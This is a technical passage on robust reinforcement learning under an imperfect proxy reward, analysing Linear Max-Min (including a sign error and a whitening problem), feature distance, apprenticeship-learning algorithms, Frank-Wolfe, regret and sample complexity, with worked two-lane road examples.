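$$\theta^* = r\,w - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{\Sigma^{-1}\Delta - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]\,w}{\sqrt{D^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}}.$$

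The quantity $D$ is the feature distance between the two policies. If the features are uncorrelated, $D^2$ is the sum of the squared changes, each measured in standard deviations of that feature under the reference policy. A feature that normally varies by 0.1 and rises by 0.3 therefore adds 9 to $D^2$. If two features instead have a correlation of 0.6, they usually rise together, and a policy that raises both by one standard deviation has $D^2 = 1.25$. A policy that raises the first and lowers the second by the same amount has $D^2 = 5$, because the two features seldom move in opposite directions under the reference policy.

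The formula changes slightly if the proxy is not a weighted sum of the features. Let $\kappa$ be the correlation between the proxy and the weighted sum that fits it best. The normalised best fit replaces $P$, and $r/\kappa$ replaces $r$. If $r$ is larger than $\kappa$, no weighted sum has a correlation as high as $r$ with the proxy, so the adversary has no reward to choose.

### Why the linear adversary misses some changes in behaviour

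The formula differs from Max-Min's only in that $D^2$ has replaced the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2$. The replacement is never larger. To see why, take the function $L-1$, the density ratio minus one, whose squared length is $\chi^2$. Now look for the weighted sum of centred features that comes closest to it. The answer is $\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\bar\phi$, and its squared length is $D^2$. This closest match is a projection, and a projection is never longer than the original. By Pythagoras,

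$$\chi^2 = D^2 + \text{(squared length of what the features cannot match)}.$$

The linear adversary cannot respond to that last term. A policy's return under any weighted sum of the known features depends only on its feature expectations, the averages of those features. The policy can therefore change its behaviour without changing its return, as long as those averages stay the same.

Requiring the reward to be a weighted sum of known features removes much of the caution of Max-Min. For example, a new traffic policy changes many details, but only the changes in average velocity, acceleration and headway add to $D^2$.

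The restriction also matters in places the reference policy never visits, where the unrestricted worst case has no lower limit. The linear adversary has to value a new place by its features, using the same weights as everywhere else, so $D$ stays finite. The problem returns only if a feature never varies under the reference policy or is always a linear function of the others. Then $\Sigma$ has no inverse, and the adversary can put an arbitrarily large weight on that direction without affecting the variance or the correlation. Liu and colleagues impose a similar condition on their uncentred matrix. They say that the reference policy has to visit varied situations, and that their matrices had full rank and caused no numerical problems.

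The same projection also tightens ORPO's guarantee, although Liu and colleagues write that it is unclear how ORPO could use a linear reward to do this. If both $P$ and $R$ are weighted sums of the features, so is $P - rR$, and the bound of Laidlaw and colleagues then holds with $D$ in place of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A designer who trusts the features could therefore keep ORPO and penalise feature distance.

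The quantity itself is not new. Duan and Wang (2020), in *Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation*, study how accurately one can predict a new policy's return from records of old behaviour. They define a chi-squared divergence restricted to a class of functions $\mathcal{Q}$:

$$\chi^2_{\mathcal{Q}}(p_1,p_2) = \sup_{f\in\mathcal{Q}}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{p_1}[f]^2}{\mathbb{E}_{p_2}[f^2]} - 1.$$

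This finds the function in $\mathcal{Q}$ whose average under the new behaviour $p_1$ is largest relative to its typical size under the old behaviour $p_2$. The result is the ordinary chi-squared divergence if $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every function, and $D^2$ if it contains only weighted sums of the features and a constant. Duan and Wang give a vector formula for terms of this kind, with the inverse of the features' second-moment matrix in the middle.

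Feature distance also appears when the weights come from human judgements. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that people compare pairs of responses. For a language model, the features would typically be the outputs of the network just before its last layer. The comparisons yield estimated weights $\hat\theta$, and the true weights probably lie within some distance $\varepsilon$ of them, where a covariance matrix of the features sets the scale. For a policy with feature expectations $\psi$, the lowest return over all weights in that range is

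$$\hat\theta^\top\psi - \varepsilon\sqrt{\psi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\psi},$$

which is again an estimated return minus a penalty on distance in feature space. Zhu and colleagues prove that some caution of this kind is necessary. They construct problems where a policy trained on the best-fitting weights has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 however many comparisons people make, while the shortfall of a cautious policy shrinks towards zero. In their setting $\varepsilon$ shrinks as well, because each comparison reveals more about the weights. The correlation $r$ describes a flaw in the proxy, and more data from the reference policy does not repair it.

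### Two policies that the adversaries rank differently

The two-lane road shows how the restriction can change which policy wins. The reference policy and proxy are the same as before, and $r = 0.6$. The agent now has two known features, $f_1$, which records speed, and $f_2$, which records the lane.

| | Fast, left lane | Fast, right lane | Slow, left lane | Slow, right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
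| $f_1$ (speed, also the proxy) | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| $f_2$ (lane) | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Policy A | 50% | 26% | 0% | 24% |
| Policy B | 32.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 17.5% |

Policy B differs from the reference policy only in driving fast more often. Policy A drives fast even more often, but its speed also depends on the lane. It never drives slowly in the left lane, and about two thirds of its fast driving happens there.

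Both features have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and they are uncorrelated, so $D^2$ is the sum of the squared feature expectations.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $f_1$ | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Average of $f_2$ | 0 | 0 |
| Squared feature distance $D^2$ | 0.2704 | 0.09 |
| Chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ | 0.5008 | 0.09 |
| Worst case, weighted sums only | **0.312** | 0.18 |
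| Worst case, any reward | −0.072 | **0.18** |

Policy A spends half its time in each lane, so its average for $f_2$ is the same as the reference policy's. The linear adversary can choose only $0.6f_1 + 0.8f_2$ or $0.6f_1 - 0.8f_2$ as the reward, and A earns 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312 under both. B earns 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18. If these are the only policies available, training against the linear adversary selects A.

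The unrestricted adversary can set a separate value for each combination of speed and lane. Against A, it sets the reward for driving fast to −0.2 in the left lane and 1.4 in the right, and the reward for driving slowly to 0.2 in the left lane and −1.4 in the right. This reward also has a correlation of 0.6 with speed, but it penalises A's sorting of speeds by lane, which the two features cannot capture. A's return falls to −0.072, below the reference policy's return of 0. B does no sorting, so its return stays at 0.18, and Max-Min selects B.

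The better choice depends on what the designer wants. If the designer cares only about speed and lane, each separately, A is guaranteed to gain at least 0.312, and choosing B gives up 0.132 of that guarantee to protect against rewards that don't match what the designer wants. If the designer also cares about which speeds go with which lanes, the reward needs a third feature, and A may do worse than the reference policy.

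### How Linear Max-Min works

Liu and colleagues' Linear Max-Min method also requires that no weight be negative. Designers often know whether more of a feature is better or worse, even if they do not know how much it matters. If every feature is signed so that more is better, the adversary can ignore a feature by giving it zero weight, but it cannot penalize an improvement in it.

On the two-lane road, suppose the designer regards the left lane as at least as good as the right. A policy takes the four actions 37.5%, 27.5%, 22.5% and 12.5% of the time, so its speed feature averages 0.30 and its lane feature averages 0.20. An adversary that may use either sign picks $0.6f_1 - 0.8f_2$, and the return is 0.18 − 0.16 = 0.02. With non-negative weights, only $0.6f_1 + 0.8f_2$ remains, so knowing the sign of one weight raises the guaranteed return to 0.34, which is more than the policy's return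 on the proxy.

The price of the extra requirement is that the neat formula for the worst case no longer applies. Liu and colleagues go back to Lagrange multipliers, which turn the conditions on the reward into adjustable charges in the objective. For fixed multipliers $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, the adversary minimises

$$\theta^\top q - \lambda_3\,\theta^\top Q\,\theta + \lambda_1 r + \lambda_3, \qquad \theta \ge 0,$$

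where

$$q = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[\phi] - \lambda_1\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[P\phi] - \lambda_2\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\phi], \qquad Q = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\phi\phi^\top].$$

The multiplier $\lambda_1$ enforces the correlation with the proxy, $\lambda_2$ the mean of 0, and $\lambda_3$ the variance of 1. The multiplier $\lambda_3$ must be negative so that the quadratic term grows with the weights and the expression has a minimum.

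The matrix $Q$ couples the weights, since changing one alters the best value of the others. To separate them, Liu and colleagues "whiten" the features, which means replacing them with mixtures $\tilde\phi = Q^{-1/2}\phi$ whose matrix is the identity. The problem then splits into one small problem for each whitened feature: minimise $q_j\theta_j - \lambda_3\theta_j^2$ over $\theta_j \ge 0$, with $q$ now computed from the whitened features. The solution is

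$$\theta_j^* = \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{q_j}{2\lambda_3}\Big).$$

Because $\lambda_3$ is negative, the adversary puts weight on the features with negative $q_j$. The policy does badly on these features once the penalties for correlation and mean are included.

It remains to find the multipliers. They have the right values when the resulting weights satisfy the original conditions, which for whitened features are

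$$\sum_j \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[P\tilde\phi_j]\,\theta_j^* = r, \qquad \sum_j \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\tilde\phi_j]\,\theta_j^* = 0, \qquad \sum_j (\theta_j^*)^2 = 1.$$

These are three equations in three unknowns, however many features there are. The formula for $\theta_j^*$ contains a maximum, so the equations have no general closed-form solution, and a numerical solver finds the multipliers.

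Before training, the algorithm runs the reference policy to find the mean and variance of the proxy. Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and record the features and the normalised proxy reward at each step.
2. Train a discriminator to estimate the density ratio, this time upside down, as $\mu_{\text{ref}}/\mu_\pi$. The matrix $Q$ is an average over the reference policy's behaviour, while the recorded features come from the current policy, and this ratio converts one into the other.
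3. Estimate $Q$ and whiten the features.
4. Estimate the averages that appear in $q$ and in the three conditions.
5. Solve for the multipliers with the Levenberg–Marquardt method, a standard routine for systems of equations, starting from $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0$ and $\lambda_3 = -1$.
6. Compute the weights and set any negative ones to zero.
7. Update the policy with the reward $\theta^{*\top}\tilde\phi$.

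The last step uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. As in Max-Min, the policy network can be as complicated as the designer likes, because only the reward has to be a weighted sum of known features.

Liu and colleagues do not derive a convergence rate for this procedure. They rely on a general result for methods that alternate a gradient step on the policy with an exact minimisation by the adversary. Under that result, the policy approaches a stationary point, where small changes no longer help, but it may not be the best policy overall.

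### The sign of the closed form

In the main text, Liu and colleagues give the solution for the weights as $\max(0, -q_j/(2\lambda_3))$. One appendix repeats this, but the appendices on the multipliers and on the implementation omit the minus sign.

The version of the formula without the minus sign is correct, because the derivative of $q_j\theta_j - \lambda_3\theta_j^2$ is $q_j - 2\lambda_3\theta_j$, which is zero at $\theta_j = q_j/(2\lambda_3)$. If $q_j = -0.4$ and $\lambda_3 = -0.5$, the best weight is 0.4, and the expression falls to −0.08. The version with the minus sign gives a weight of 0 and a value of 0.

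Because of this error, a program written from the main text alone would put weight on the features where the policy does well and none on those where it does badly. The step-by-step description of the algorithm has the correct sign, so the mistake is probably confined to the printed derivation.

### Non-negative weights on mixed features

Whitening creates a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues first require the weights on the original features to be non-negative. After whitening, they instead require the weights on the whitened features to be non-negative, which is a different constraint because the whitened features are mixtures of the original ones.

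Requiring the whitened weights to be non-negative can be too loose or too strict, depending on how the features are correlated. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. The algorithm allows the whitened weights (1, 0) because they are non-negative. In terms of the original features, however, these weights are about (1.19, −0.40), so the adversary rewards the policy for making the second feature worse. If the correlation is −0.6 instead, the acceptable original weights (1, 0) become about (0.95, −0.32) after whitening, so the algorithm excludes them.

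The result of the test also depends on which matrix one uses to whiten the features, which is an arbitrary choice. Several matrices can whiten the same features, and their results differ by a rotation. This rotation doesn't affect the worst case if weights may have either sign, but it does if they must be non-negative. For the two features with a correlation of 0.6, original weights in the ratio −0.5 to 1 pass the test if one whitens with the Cholesky decomposition, a standard way to factor a matrix, but fail it if one uses the symmetric square root. Liu and colleagues mention the Cholesky decomposition, but their proof uses the symmetric root.

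Even where requiring non-negative weights is meaningful, it can conflict with the chosen correlation, because it limits how much two weight vectors can differ. If the proxy gives equal weight to three uncorrelated, normalised features, every other non-negative weighting has a correlation of at least about 0.58 with it. A designer who sets $r = 0.3$ therefore leaves the adversary no allowed reward.

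Liu and colleagues whiten the features only to get a formula. They point out that, for fixed multipliers, the problem with the original weights is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves reliably. With a handful of features, solving this program directly takes little computation and keeps the meaning of the weights.

### Features with a non-zero mean

Liu and colleagues' third condition requires the reward to have a mean of 0 under the reference policy. Meeting it usually means subtracting a constant from the reward. Unrestricted rewards allow this, but a weighted sum of uncentred features generally cannot reproduce the subtraction. In the traffic example, the reference policy's raw proxy return is about 1,474, so normalising the proxy means subtracting a large constant. The normalised proxy is then not a weighted sum of raw velocity, acceleration and headway, unless some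 combination of them happens to be constant, so the set of linear rewards excludes it.

The three weights must satisfy two linear equations, for the mean and the correlation, and one quadratic equation, for the variance. The linear equations restrict the weights to a line, which meets the quadratic surface in at most two points. The adversary in the traffic and pandemic experiments would then have at most two weight vectors to choose from, even before the sign requirement is applied. With centred features, it would have a whole circle of them.

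The conditions as first stated cannot be met in the pandemic task. Liu and colleagues describe all of its features as penalties, so they are never positive. A sum of penalties with non-negative weights is never positive either, so its mean can be 0 only if it is always 0, and then its variance is 0 rather than the required 1. The algorithm may still find weights, because the whitened requirement sometimes lets the original weights be negative.

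Centring the features solves all of these problems, as does the equivalent step of adding a constant feature whose weight may have either sign. Either change removes the second of the three equations, along with $\lambda_2$. The published algorithm estimates the features' means and solves for $\lambda_2$, which suggests that its features were not centred.

A designer can test whether the solver has succeeded by checking that the computed weights satisfy all the conditions and minimise the Lagrangian for some multipliers. The penalty terms are zero for any weights that satisfy the conditions, so the Lagrangian equals the return for those weights. If the computed weights pass both checks, no allowed reward can give a lower return. This guarantee fails if the weights break the conditions, as they can when a program sets negative weights to zero after solving the equations.

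Outsiders can check one part of this test, that the squares of the whitened weights add up to 1, and the published weights mostly pass it. For the finished Linear Max-Min policy in the traffic task, Liu and colleagues report weights of 0.64, 0.07 and 0.76, whose squares add up to 0.99. In the pandemic task they report 0.001, 0.23 and 0.02, whose squares add up to only 0.05. Either the pandemic weights are in different units, or the solver did not satisfy the variance condition.

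### Reading the worst-case weights

A person can inspect a worst-case reward that has only three weights. Liu and colleagues present this as a main advantage of the linear method. They argue that the weights show which features are most open to exploitation, and that a designer can use them to revise the proxy. The method also works on finished policies from any source, because computing the worst weights for a policy requires only its behaviour.

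The formula for $\theta^*$ shows what a weight means. With uncorrelated, normalised features, it becomes

$$\theta_i^* = (r + c\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P])\,w_i - c\,\Delta_i, \qquad c = \frac{\sqrt{1-r^2}}{\sqrt{D^2-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}}.$$

A feature can therefore get a large worst-case weight either because the proxy already gives it a large weight $w_i$ or because the policy has made it worse, so that $\Delta_i$ is negative. Only the second is a sign that the policy is sacrificing the feature, so a designer should compare the worst-case weights with the proxy's before drawing that conclusion.

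Liu and colleagues plotted the weights during training. In the traffic task, the weights fluctuated rapidly for the first 50 epochs and then settled between about epoch 100 and epoch 250. Acceleration had by far the largest weight, ranging from 0 to 2 with sharp spikes. The velocity weight stayed small and fairly steady, and the headway weight never rose above about 0.05 and ended near zero. The researchers conclude that policies trained on this proxy tend to exploit aggressive acceleration, and that headway is less of a risk or already agrees with the reference policy.

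In the pandemic task, the weights still had not settled after 260 epochs. The weight on smooth changes was the steadiest of the three and was often above zero. The weights on the "lower stage" feature and on infections spiked occasionally, but the infection weight never dominated. Liu and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to the complicated dynamics of an epidemic, in which the adversary keeps finding new weaknesses as the policy changes.

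Another explanation is that such fluctuations are built into max-min training. A policy improves its worst case by raising its return under the worst reward, until a second reward gives an equally low return. Good policies therefore tend to have two or more rewards tied for worst, and a tiny change in behaviour can switch which one is worst. Policy A on the two-lane road is at such a tie, since the lane weights 0.8 and −0.8 give it the same return. If it drifts slightly to the left, the worst lane weight is −0.8, and if it drifts slightly to the right, it is 0.8. A designer who looked at a single moment in training would conclude that one lane was dangerous, and a moment later that the other was, so an average over many updates is more informative.

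The units of the weights matter even more. Liu and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite from the finished traffic policies as from the training curves. They find that headway has the highest weight for all methods and is the feature most exposed to reward hacking, while acceleration has a low weight and may be less prone to it.

| Linear Max-Min in the traffic task | Velocity | Acceleration | Headway |
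|---|---|---|---|
| During training | small and steady | largest, 0 to 2 | 0 to 0.05, ending near 0 |
| Finished policy | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.76 |

A difference in scale could account for this. Weights on whitened features cannot exceed 1 if the reward has a variance of 1, so the training curves, which reach 2, may show weights on the original features. The weights of the finished policies look like weights on whitened features. If a feature has mean 0 and is uncorrelated with the others, its whitened weight is its original weight times its standard deviation. A feature that varies a lot, such as headway if the simulator measures it in metres, could then have a tiny original weight and a large whitened one. Both sets of numbers might be correct, but a designer who didn't know which scale each one used could fix the wrong part of the proxy.

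It is safer to look at each feature's contribution to the worst-case return, $\theta_i^*\Delta_i$, calculated with the original, centred features. These contributions do not depend on the features' units, and they add up to the worst-case return. For the policy on the two-lane road with average features of 0.30 and 0.20, and with weights of either sign allowed, speed contributes 0.18 and the lane −0.16. Nearly all of the guaranteed benefit from driving faster would therefore disappear if the left lane were undesirable. If the designer thinks that is a real possibility, the proxy should include the lane. If not, ruling out negative weights on the lane makes the agent less cautious.

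Liu and colleagues also describe the worst-case weights as sparse, meaning that many of them are zero, which makes them easier to read. This sparsity comes from the non-negativity requirement, not the linear form. An adversary that can use either sign usually gives every feature some weight. Under the whitened requirement, the zeros also apply to mixtures of features rather than to the original features. When the second whitened weight is zero, the worst reward can still give the second original feature a nonzero weight, as in (1.19, −0.40).

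## What does the linear form save in computation and data?

Choosing a few weights instead of a reward for every state-action pair saves very little in small problems but matters a lot in large ones. There, it lets a designer solve the max-min problem with a series of ordinary training runs and find the worst reward with much less data.

### Fewer numbers for the adversary to choose

If the designer can list all the states and knows the transition probabilities, max-min training is manageable without any features. A table of non-negative numbers $\mu(s,a)$ is the occupancy measure of some policy if, for every state $s'$,

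$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mu(s,a),$$

where $p_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$. The left side is the share of time the agent spends in $s'$, and the right side adds up the starts there and the arrivals from elsewhere. These conditions are linear in $\mu$, and so is the return under any single reward. The worst-case return is the lowest of many linear functions, which makes it concave, so it has no misleading local peaks. If the reward set is convex, the adversary's side of the problem is just as well behaved. With 1,000 states and 5 actions there are 5,000 unknowns, which standard software can handle.

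Max-Min fits this description too. Its penalty is a multiple of the length of $L_\perp$, the part of the policy's change that the proxy does not account for. Since $L_\perp$ changes linearly with $\mu$, the objective is concave. So the game is convex even without linear rewards, and Max-Min has a formula for the worst reward that does not require them.

The linear form saves computation and data when there are too many states to list. Ten measurements, each rounded to ten levels, give ten billion states. To use the Max-Min formula, the designer needs the density ratio at every state-action pair the policy visits, but finding the worst weights requires only the policy's $k$ feature expectations and a few averages from the reference policy. With either method, the agent still has to learn what to do in each of those states.

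### Matching an expert's features

Abbeel and Ng used known features for apprenticeship learning, in which an agent learns from an expert whose reward nobody has written down. Let $\psi_E$ be the expert's feature expectations. If the learner's are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of them, then for every weight vector $\theta$ of length at most 1,

$$|\theta^\top\psi(\pi) - \theta^\top\psi_E| \le \lVert\psi(\pi)-\psi_E\rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

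The learner earns almost the same return as the expert whatever the true weights are, so it does not need to find them. It usually could not find them anyway, because many different weightings generally lead to the same feature expectations (Gleave and Toyer, 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

One version of the algorithm keeps a list of policies and looks for the weights on which the expert beats all of them by the widest margin:

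$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert\le 1}\ \min_j\ \theta^\top\big(\psi_E - \psi(\pi_j)\big).$$

It then trains a new policy on those weights and adds it to the list. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) describes the search for weights as a support vector machine problem, where a classifier separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, called the margin. One group contains only the expert, and the other contains the policies found so far. The margin equals the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture of listed policies, so once it falls below $\varepsilon$, some mixture is close enough to the expert.

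The second version, the projection method, is simpler. It keeps a running mixture with feature expectations $\bar\psi$ and uses the remaining gap, $\psi_E - \bar\psi$, as the next weights. It trains a policy on these weights, then moves the mixture towards that policy until the gap is as small as possible. In an invented example, the expert's feature expectations are (0.5, 0.3), and the learner can mix three policies with feature expectations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

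| Round | Weights | Best policy for them | Share given to it | Mixture afterwards | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | (0, 0) | 0.58 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.3) | (1, 0) | 50% | (0.5, 0) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0, 0.3) | (0, 1) | 24% | (0.38, 0.24) | 0.13 |
| 3 | (0.12, 0.06) | (1, 0) | 14% | (0.46, 0.21) | 0.10 |

The result is a mixed policy, which picks one of its member policies at random at the start and follows it throughout, but a single policy can have the same feature expectations. *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) describes how to construct one by averaging the members' occupancy measures and, in each state, choosing each action with probability proportional to its share of that average. This requires the occupancy measures themselves, so keeping the mixture is easier in a large problem.

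### Apprenticeship learning as a game

A learner that matches the expert also copies the expert's faults. Syed and Schapire avoid this by maximising the worst-case lead over the expert instead:

$$v^* = \max_\pi\,\min_\theta\ \theta^\top\big(\psi(\pi)-\psi_E\big),$$

where the weights are non-negative and sum to one. The lead $v^*$ is never negative. To see why, let the adversary move first, which leaves the value of this game unchanged. The learner can then choose the best policy for a known reward, and that policy does at least as well as the expert. If some policy beats the expert on every feature, $v^*$ is positive.

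Syed and Schapire find this policy with multiplicative weights, a general method for playing large games. For $T$ rounds of training and $k$ features, they set $\beta = 1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$, which is slightly below 1. With feature values between −1 and 1, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every feature a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to get $\theta$.
3. Train a policy on the reward $\theta^\top\phi$.
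4. Measure its feature expectations, and give each feature a score $g_i = (\psi_i(\pi)-\psi_{E,i}+2)/4$, which lies between 0 and 1.
5. Multiply each weight by $\beta^{g_i}$ and go back to step 2.

After $T$ rounds, the output is a mixture of all the trained policies in equal shares.

When the learner is ahead of the expert on a feature, that feature gets a higher score and so loses weight relative to the others. The changes are small. With three features and 100 rounds, if the first policy leads the expert by 0.4 on one feature, trails by 0.4 on another and ties on the third, the first feature's weight falls from 33.3% to 32.9% and the second's rises to 33.8%.

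Larger steps could prevent the method from settling. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, an essay from an online encyclopaedia, warns that two players who only respond to each other's last move can cycle indefinitely. Suppose the available policies have feature expectations (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the adversary always puts all its weight on the feature the current policy neglects, the learner keeps switching between the two policies. Either policy alone has a worst-case return of 0, while an equal mixture of the two guarantees 0.5.

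How many rounds does this take? Let $\varepsilon$ be the acceptable shortfall in average reward per step. If each training run finds the best policy and the features are exactly right, Syed and Schapire's bound becomes

$$T \ge \frac{81\ln k}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the bound is about 4,450 rounds with 3 features and 23,100 with 300. The corresponding bound for the projection method grows like $k\ln k$, where $k$ is the number of features, so it increases more than a hundredfold over the same range.

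The dependence on $k$ is impressive, but each round requires a full training run. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) makes this point about both methods and proposes optimising the policy directly. If one run took five hours, 4,450 runs would take two and a half years. The bound is a worst case, and starting each run from the previous policy should shorten the run, but the running time explains why few people would apply the algorithm unchanged to a large simulator.

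Syed and Schapire's algorithm fully optimizes the policy for the current weights and changes the weights slowly. Linear Max-Min instead changes the policy slowly and fully optimizes the weights against the current policy, so it needs only one training run, which took 250 iterations in the traffic task. However, it lacks the earlier algorithm's bound on the distance from the best worst-case return.

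Syed and Schapire's algorithm also works without an expert. Setting $\psi_E$ to zero turns the objective into the worst-case return over all non-negative weights that sum to one. In a small problem, a linear program can solve this version directly by maximising a number $v$ such that every feature expectation is at least $v$. This version does not use the proxy. A designer who trusts the proxy somewhat would add the correlation condition, which rules out many of the harshest weightings.

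Syed and Schapire observe that at least one policy in the mixture must satisfy the same guarantee as the whole. This is true for any given reward, because the best policy in the mixture does at least as well as the average. But which policy that is depends on the true weights, which are unknown, so someone who wants a single policy can't tell which one to pick.

### Moving towards one corner at a time

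Geometry gives another way to speed up the computation. Each policy's feature expectations are a point in $k$-dimensional space, and the points for all policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies. The polytope may have an enormous number of corners, since even 20 states with 4 actions each allow $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, such policies.

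Computing such a shape in full is infeasible. Finding its furthest corner in a given direction is much easier, because that means finding the best policy for one set of weights, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The conditional gradient method, also called Frank–Wolfe, only needs to solve problems of this kind. At each step, it finds the furthest corner in the direction that improves the objective fastest from the current point, then moves part of the way there. Zahavy and colleagues show that the projection method of Abbeel and Ng is this algorithm applied to minimizing the distance to the expert.

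Results from optimisation theory then apply. The standard method needs a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. Much of the slowness comes from unhelpful early policies that keep some share of the mixture. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which take weight from such policies, and prove that the number of rounds then grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so each halving of the error adds a fixed number of rounds. The bound includes a constant that depends on the number of features and the discount factor, so it does not guarantee a small total, but away steps were also faster in their experiments. Methods like Syed and Schapire's cannot improve on $1/\varepsilon^2$.

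The number of features also limits how many policies a mixture needs. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in a $k$-dimensional polytope is a mixture of at most $k+1$ corners. Four deterministic policies are therefore enough against an adversary that reweights velocity, acceleration and headway, however complicated the traffic is.

In principle, the same method could maximise the worst-case return over r-correlated weights, which is a concave function of the feature expectations. Its gradient is the worst-case weight vector $\theta^*$, so each round would train a policy on $\theta^*$ and mix it in. But the gradient does not exist where several weight vectors tie for worst, as they do at the reference policy. The standard method's guarantees require a smooth objective, so a designer would first have to smooth this one.

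### Regret and sets of policies

Features help even more with minimax regret. For a policy $\pi$ and weights $\theta$, the regret is

$$\max_{\pi'}\theta^\top\psi(\pi') - \theta^\top\psi(\pi).$$

The first term of the regret is the maximum of many linear functions of $\theta$, so the regret is convex in $\theta$. This makes regret harder to handle than worst-case return, because an adversary maximising a convex function can get stuck at a local maximum. But if the plausible weights form a polytope, the regret always reaches its maximum at one of the corners.

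If each of three weights has its own range, the set of possible weights has eight corners. The designer trains the best policy for each corner, records its return and chooses the policy whose largest shortfall across the eight is smallest. For example, in the earlier table of three made-up policies, policy C has a regret of 4 under $R_1$ and 3 under $R_2$, but only 0.5 under their average, so checking the two ends is enough.

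Checking every corner works only while $k$ is small. Twenty features give about a million corners, and a separate range for every state-action pair gives far too many to check. Regan and Boutilier's exact method, which uses yes-or-no variables, handles problems of that kind. The r-correlated weights do not form a polytope. With three features they lie on a circle, which the designer could cover with closely spaced points.

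Sometimes the weights become known after training, for example when a user states a preference. An agent with several stored policies can then choose among them without further training, because the policies' feature expectations determine their returns under any weights. Liu and colleagues note that research on successor features, which predict the discounted features that will follow each state and action, relies on this separation between how the world behaves and what the reward is.

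A designer can build the set by repeatedly finding the weights for which the best stored policy has the lowest return, and training a new policy on them. Suppose the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and the stored policies have feature expectations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The worst weights are then (0.5, 0.5), for which both policies have a return of 0.5. If training on these weights produces a policy with feature expectations (0.7, 0.7), the set's worst-case return rises to 0.7.

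However, the new policy on its own also guarantees 0.7. By the minmax theorem, the best fixed mixture of the stored policies always has the same worst-case return as choosing among them once the weights are known. The set can earn more when the weights are not the worst case. With weights (1, 0), it earns 1 and the single policy earns 0.7. Regret is the better criterion for choosing a set because it reflects this advantage, which worst-case return does not. Lutz and colleagues use regret for small sets of policies.

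### Averages need less data than density ratios

Feature expectations are averages, and it is easy to work out how much data an average needs. Suppose each feature lies between 0 and 1. Run the policy $n$ times, and compute the discounted average of each feature in each run. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of sample averages, all $k$ estimates are within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

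of the true values with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, 3 features need 958 runs and 300 features need 1,879. The runs can be fairly short. With $\gamma = 0.99$, everything after step 460 carries less than 1% of the total weight.

The bound also shows when there is too little data. Liu and colleagues estimated a policy's worst-case return from 200 runs in the traffic task and 20 in the pandemic task. With three features, the bound guarantees errors of at most 0.11 and 0.35 of each feature's range, respectively. The actual errors are probably smaller, because features rarely swing between their extremes from one run to the next.

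The slow growth with $k$ depends on how the designer limits the weights. If the weights sum to one, an error of 0.05 in every feature changes the return by at most 0.05. The r-correlated weights have no such limit, so errors in all the features can add up. If the new policy's features vary about as much as the reference policy's, sampling noise adds roughly $k/n$ to the squared feature distance $D^2$ for $k$ features and $n$ runs. With 1,000 runs, this is 0.003 for 3 features but 1 for 1,000 features. At 1,000 features, a policy identical to the reference policy would therefore appear to be one standard deviation away from it.

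Density ratios are harder to estimate than averages. The error bound of Liu and colleagues shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for an average. Their proof first shows that the discriminator's loss comes within about $n^{-1/2}$ of its minimum. Near that minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so the error may be as large as the square root of $n^{-1/2}$, which is $n^{-1/4}$.

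The comparison of rates probably exaggerates the difference. For a discriminator with a fixed number of parameters that can represent the true ratio, standard statistical theory gives errors that shrink like $n^{-1/2}$, the same as for averages. The constants are a bigger concern. The proof assumes that the ratio lies between two positive limits. If these are 0.1 and 10, the bound needs more than $10^{17}$ samples to fall below 0.1. Real errors may be far smaller, but the theorem gives a designer no practical sample size. It also does not apply if the new policy visits places that the reference policy never does, because the ratio there is infinite.

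### Why Linear Max-Min still trains a discriminator

In theory, the linear method needs no density ratio. It uses the new policy's feature expectations and three kinds of averages over the reference policy's behaviour: the features' means, their covariances, and their correlations with the proxy. The number of variances and covariances grows from six with three features to 5,050 with 100.

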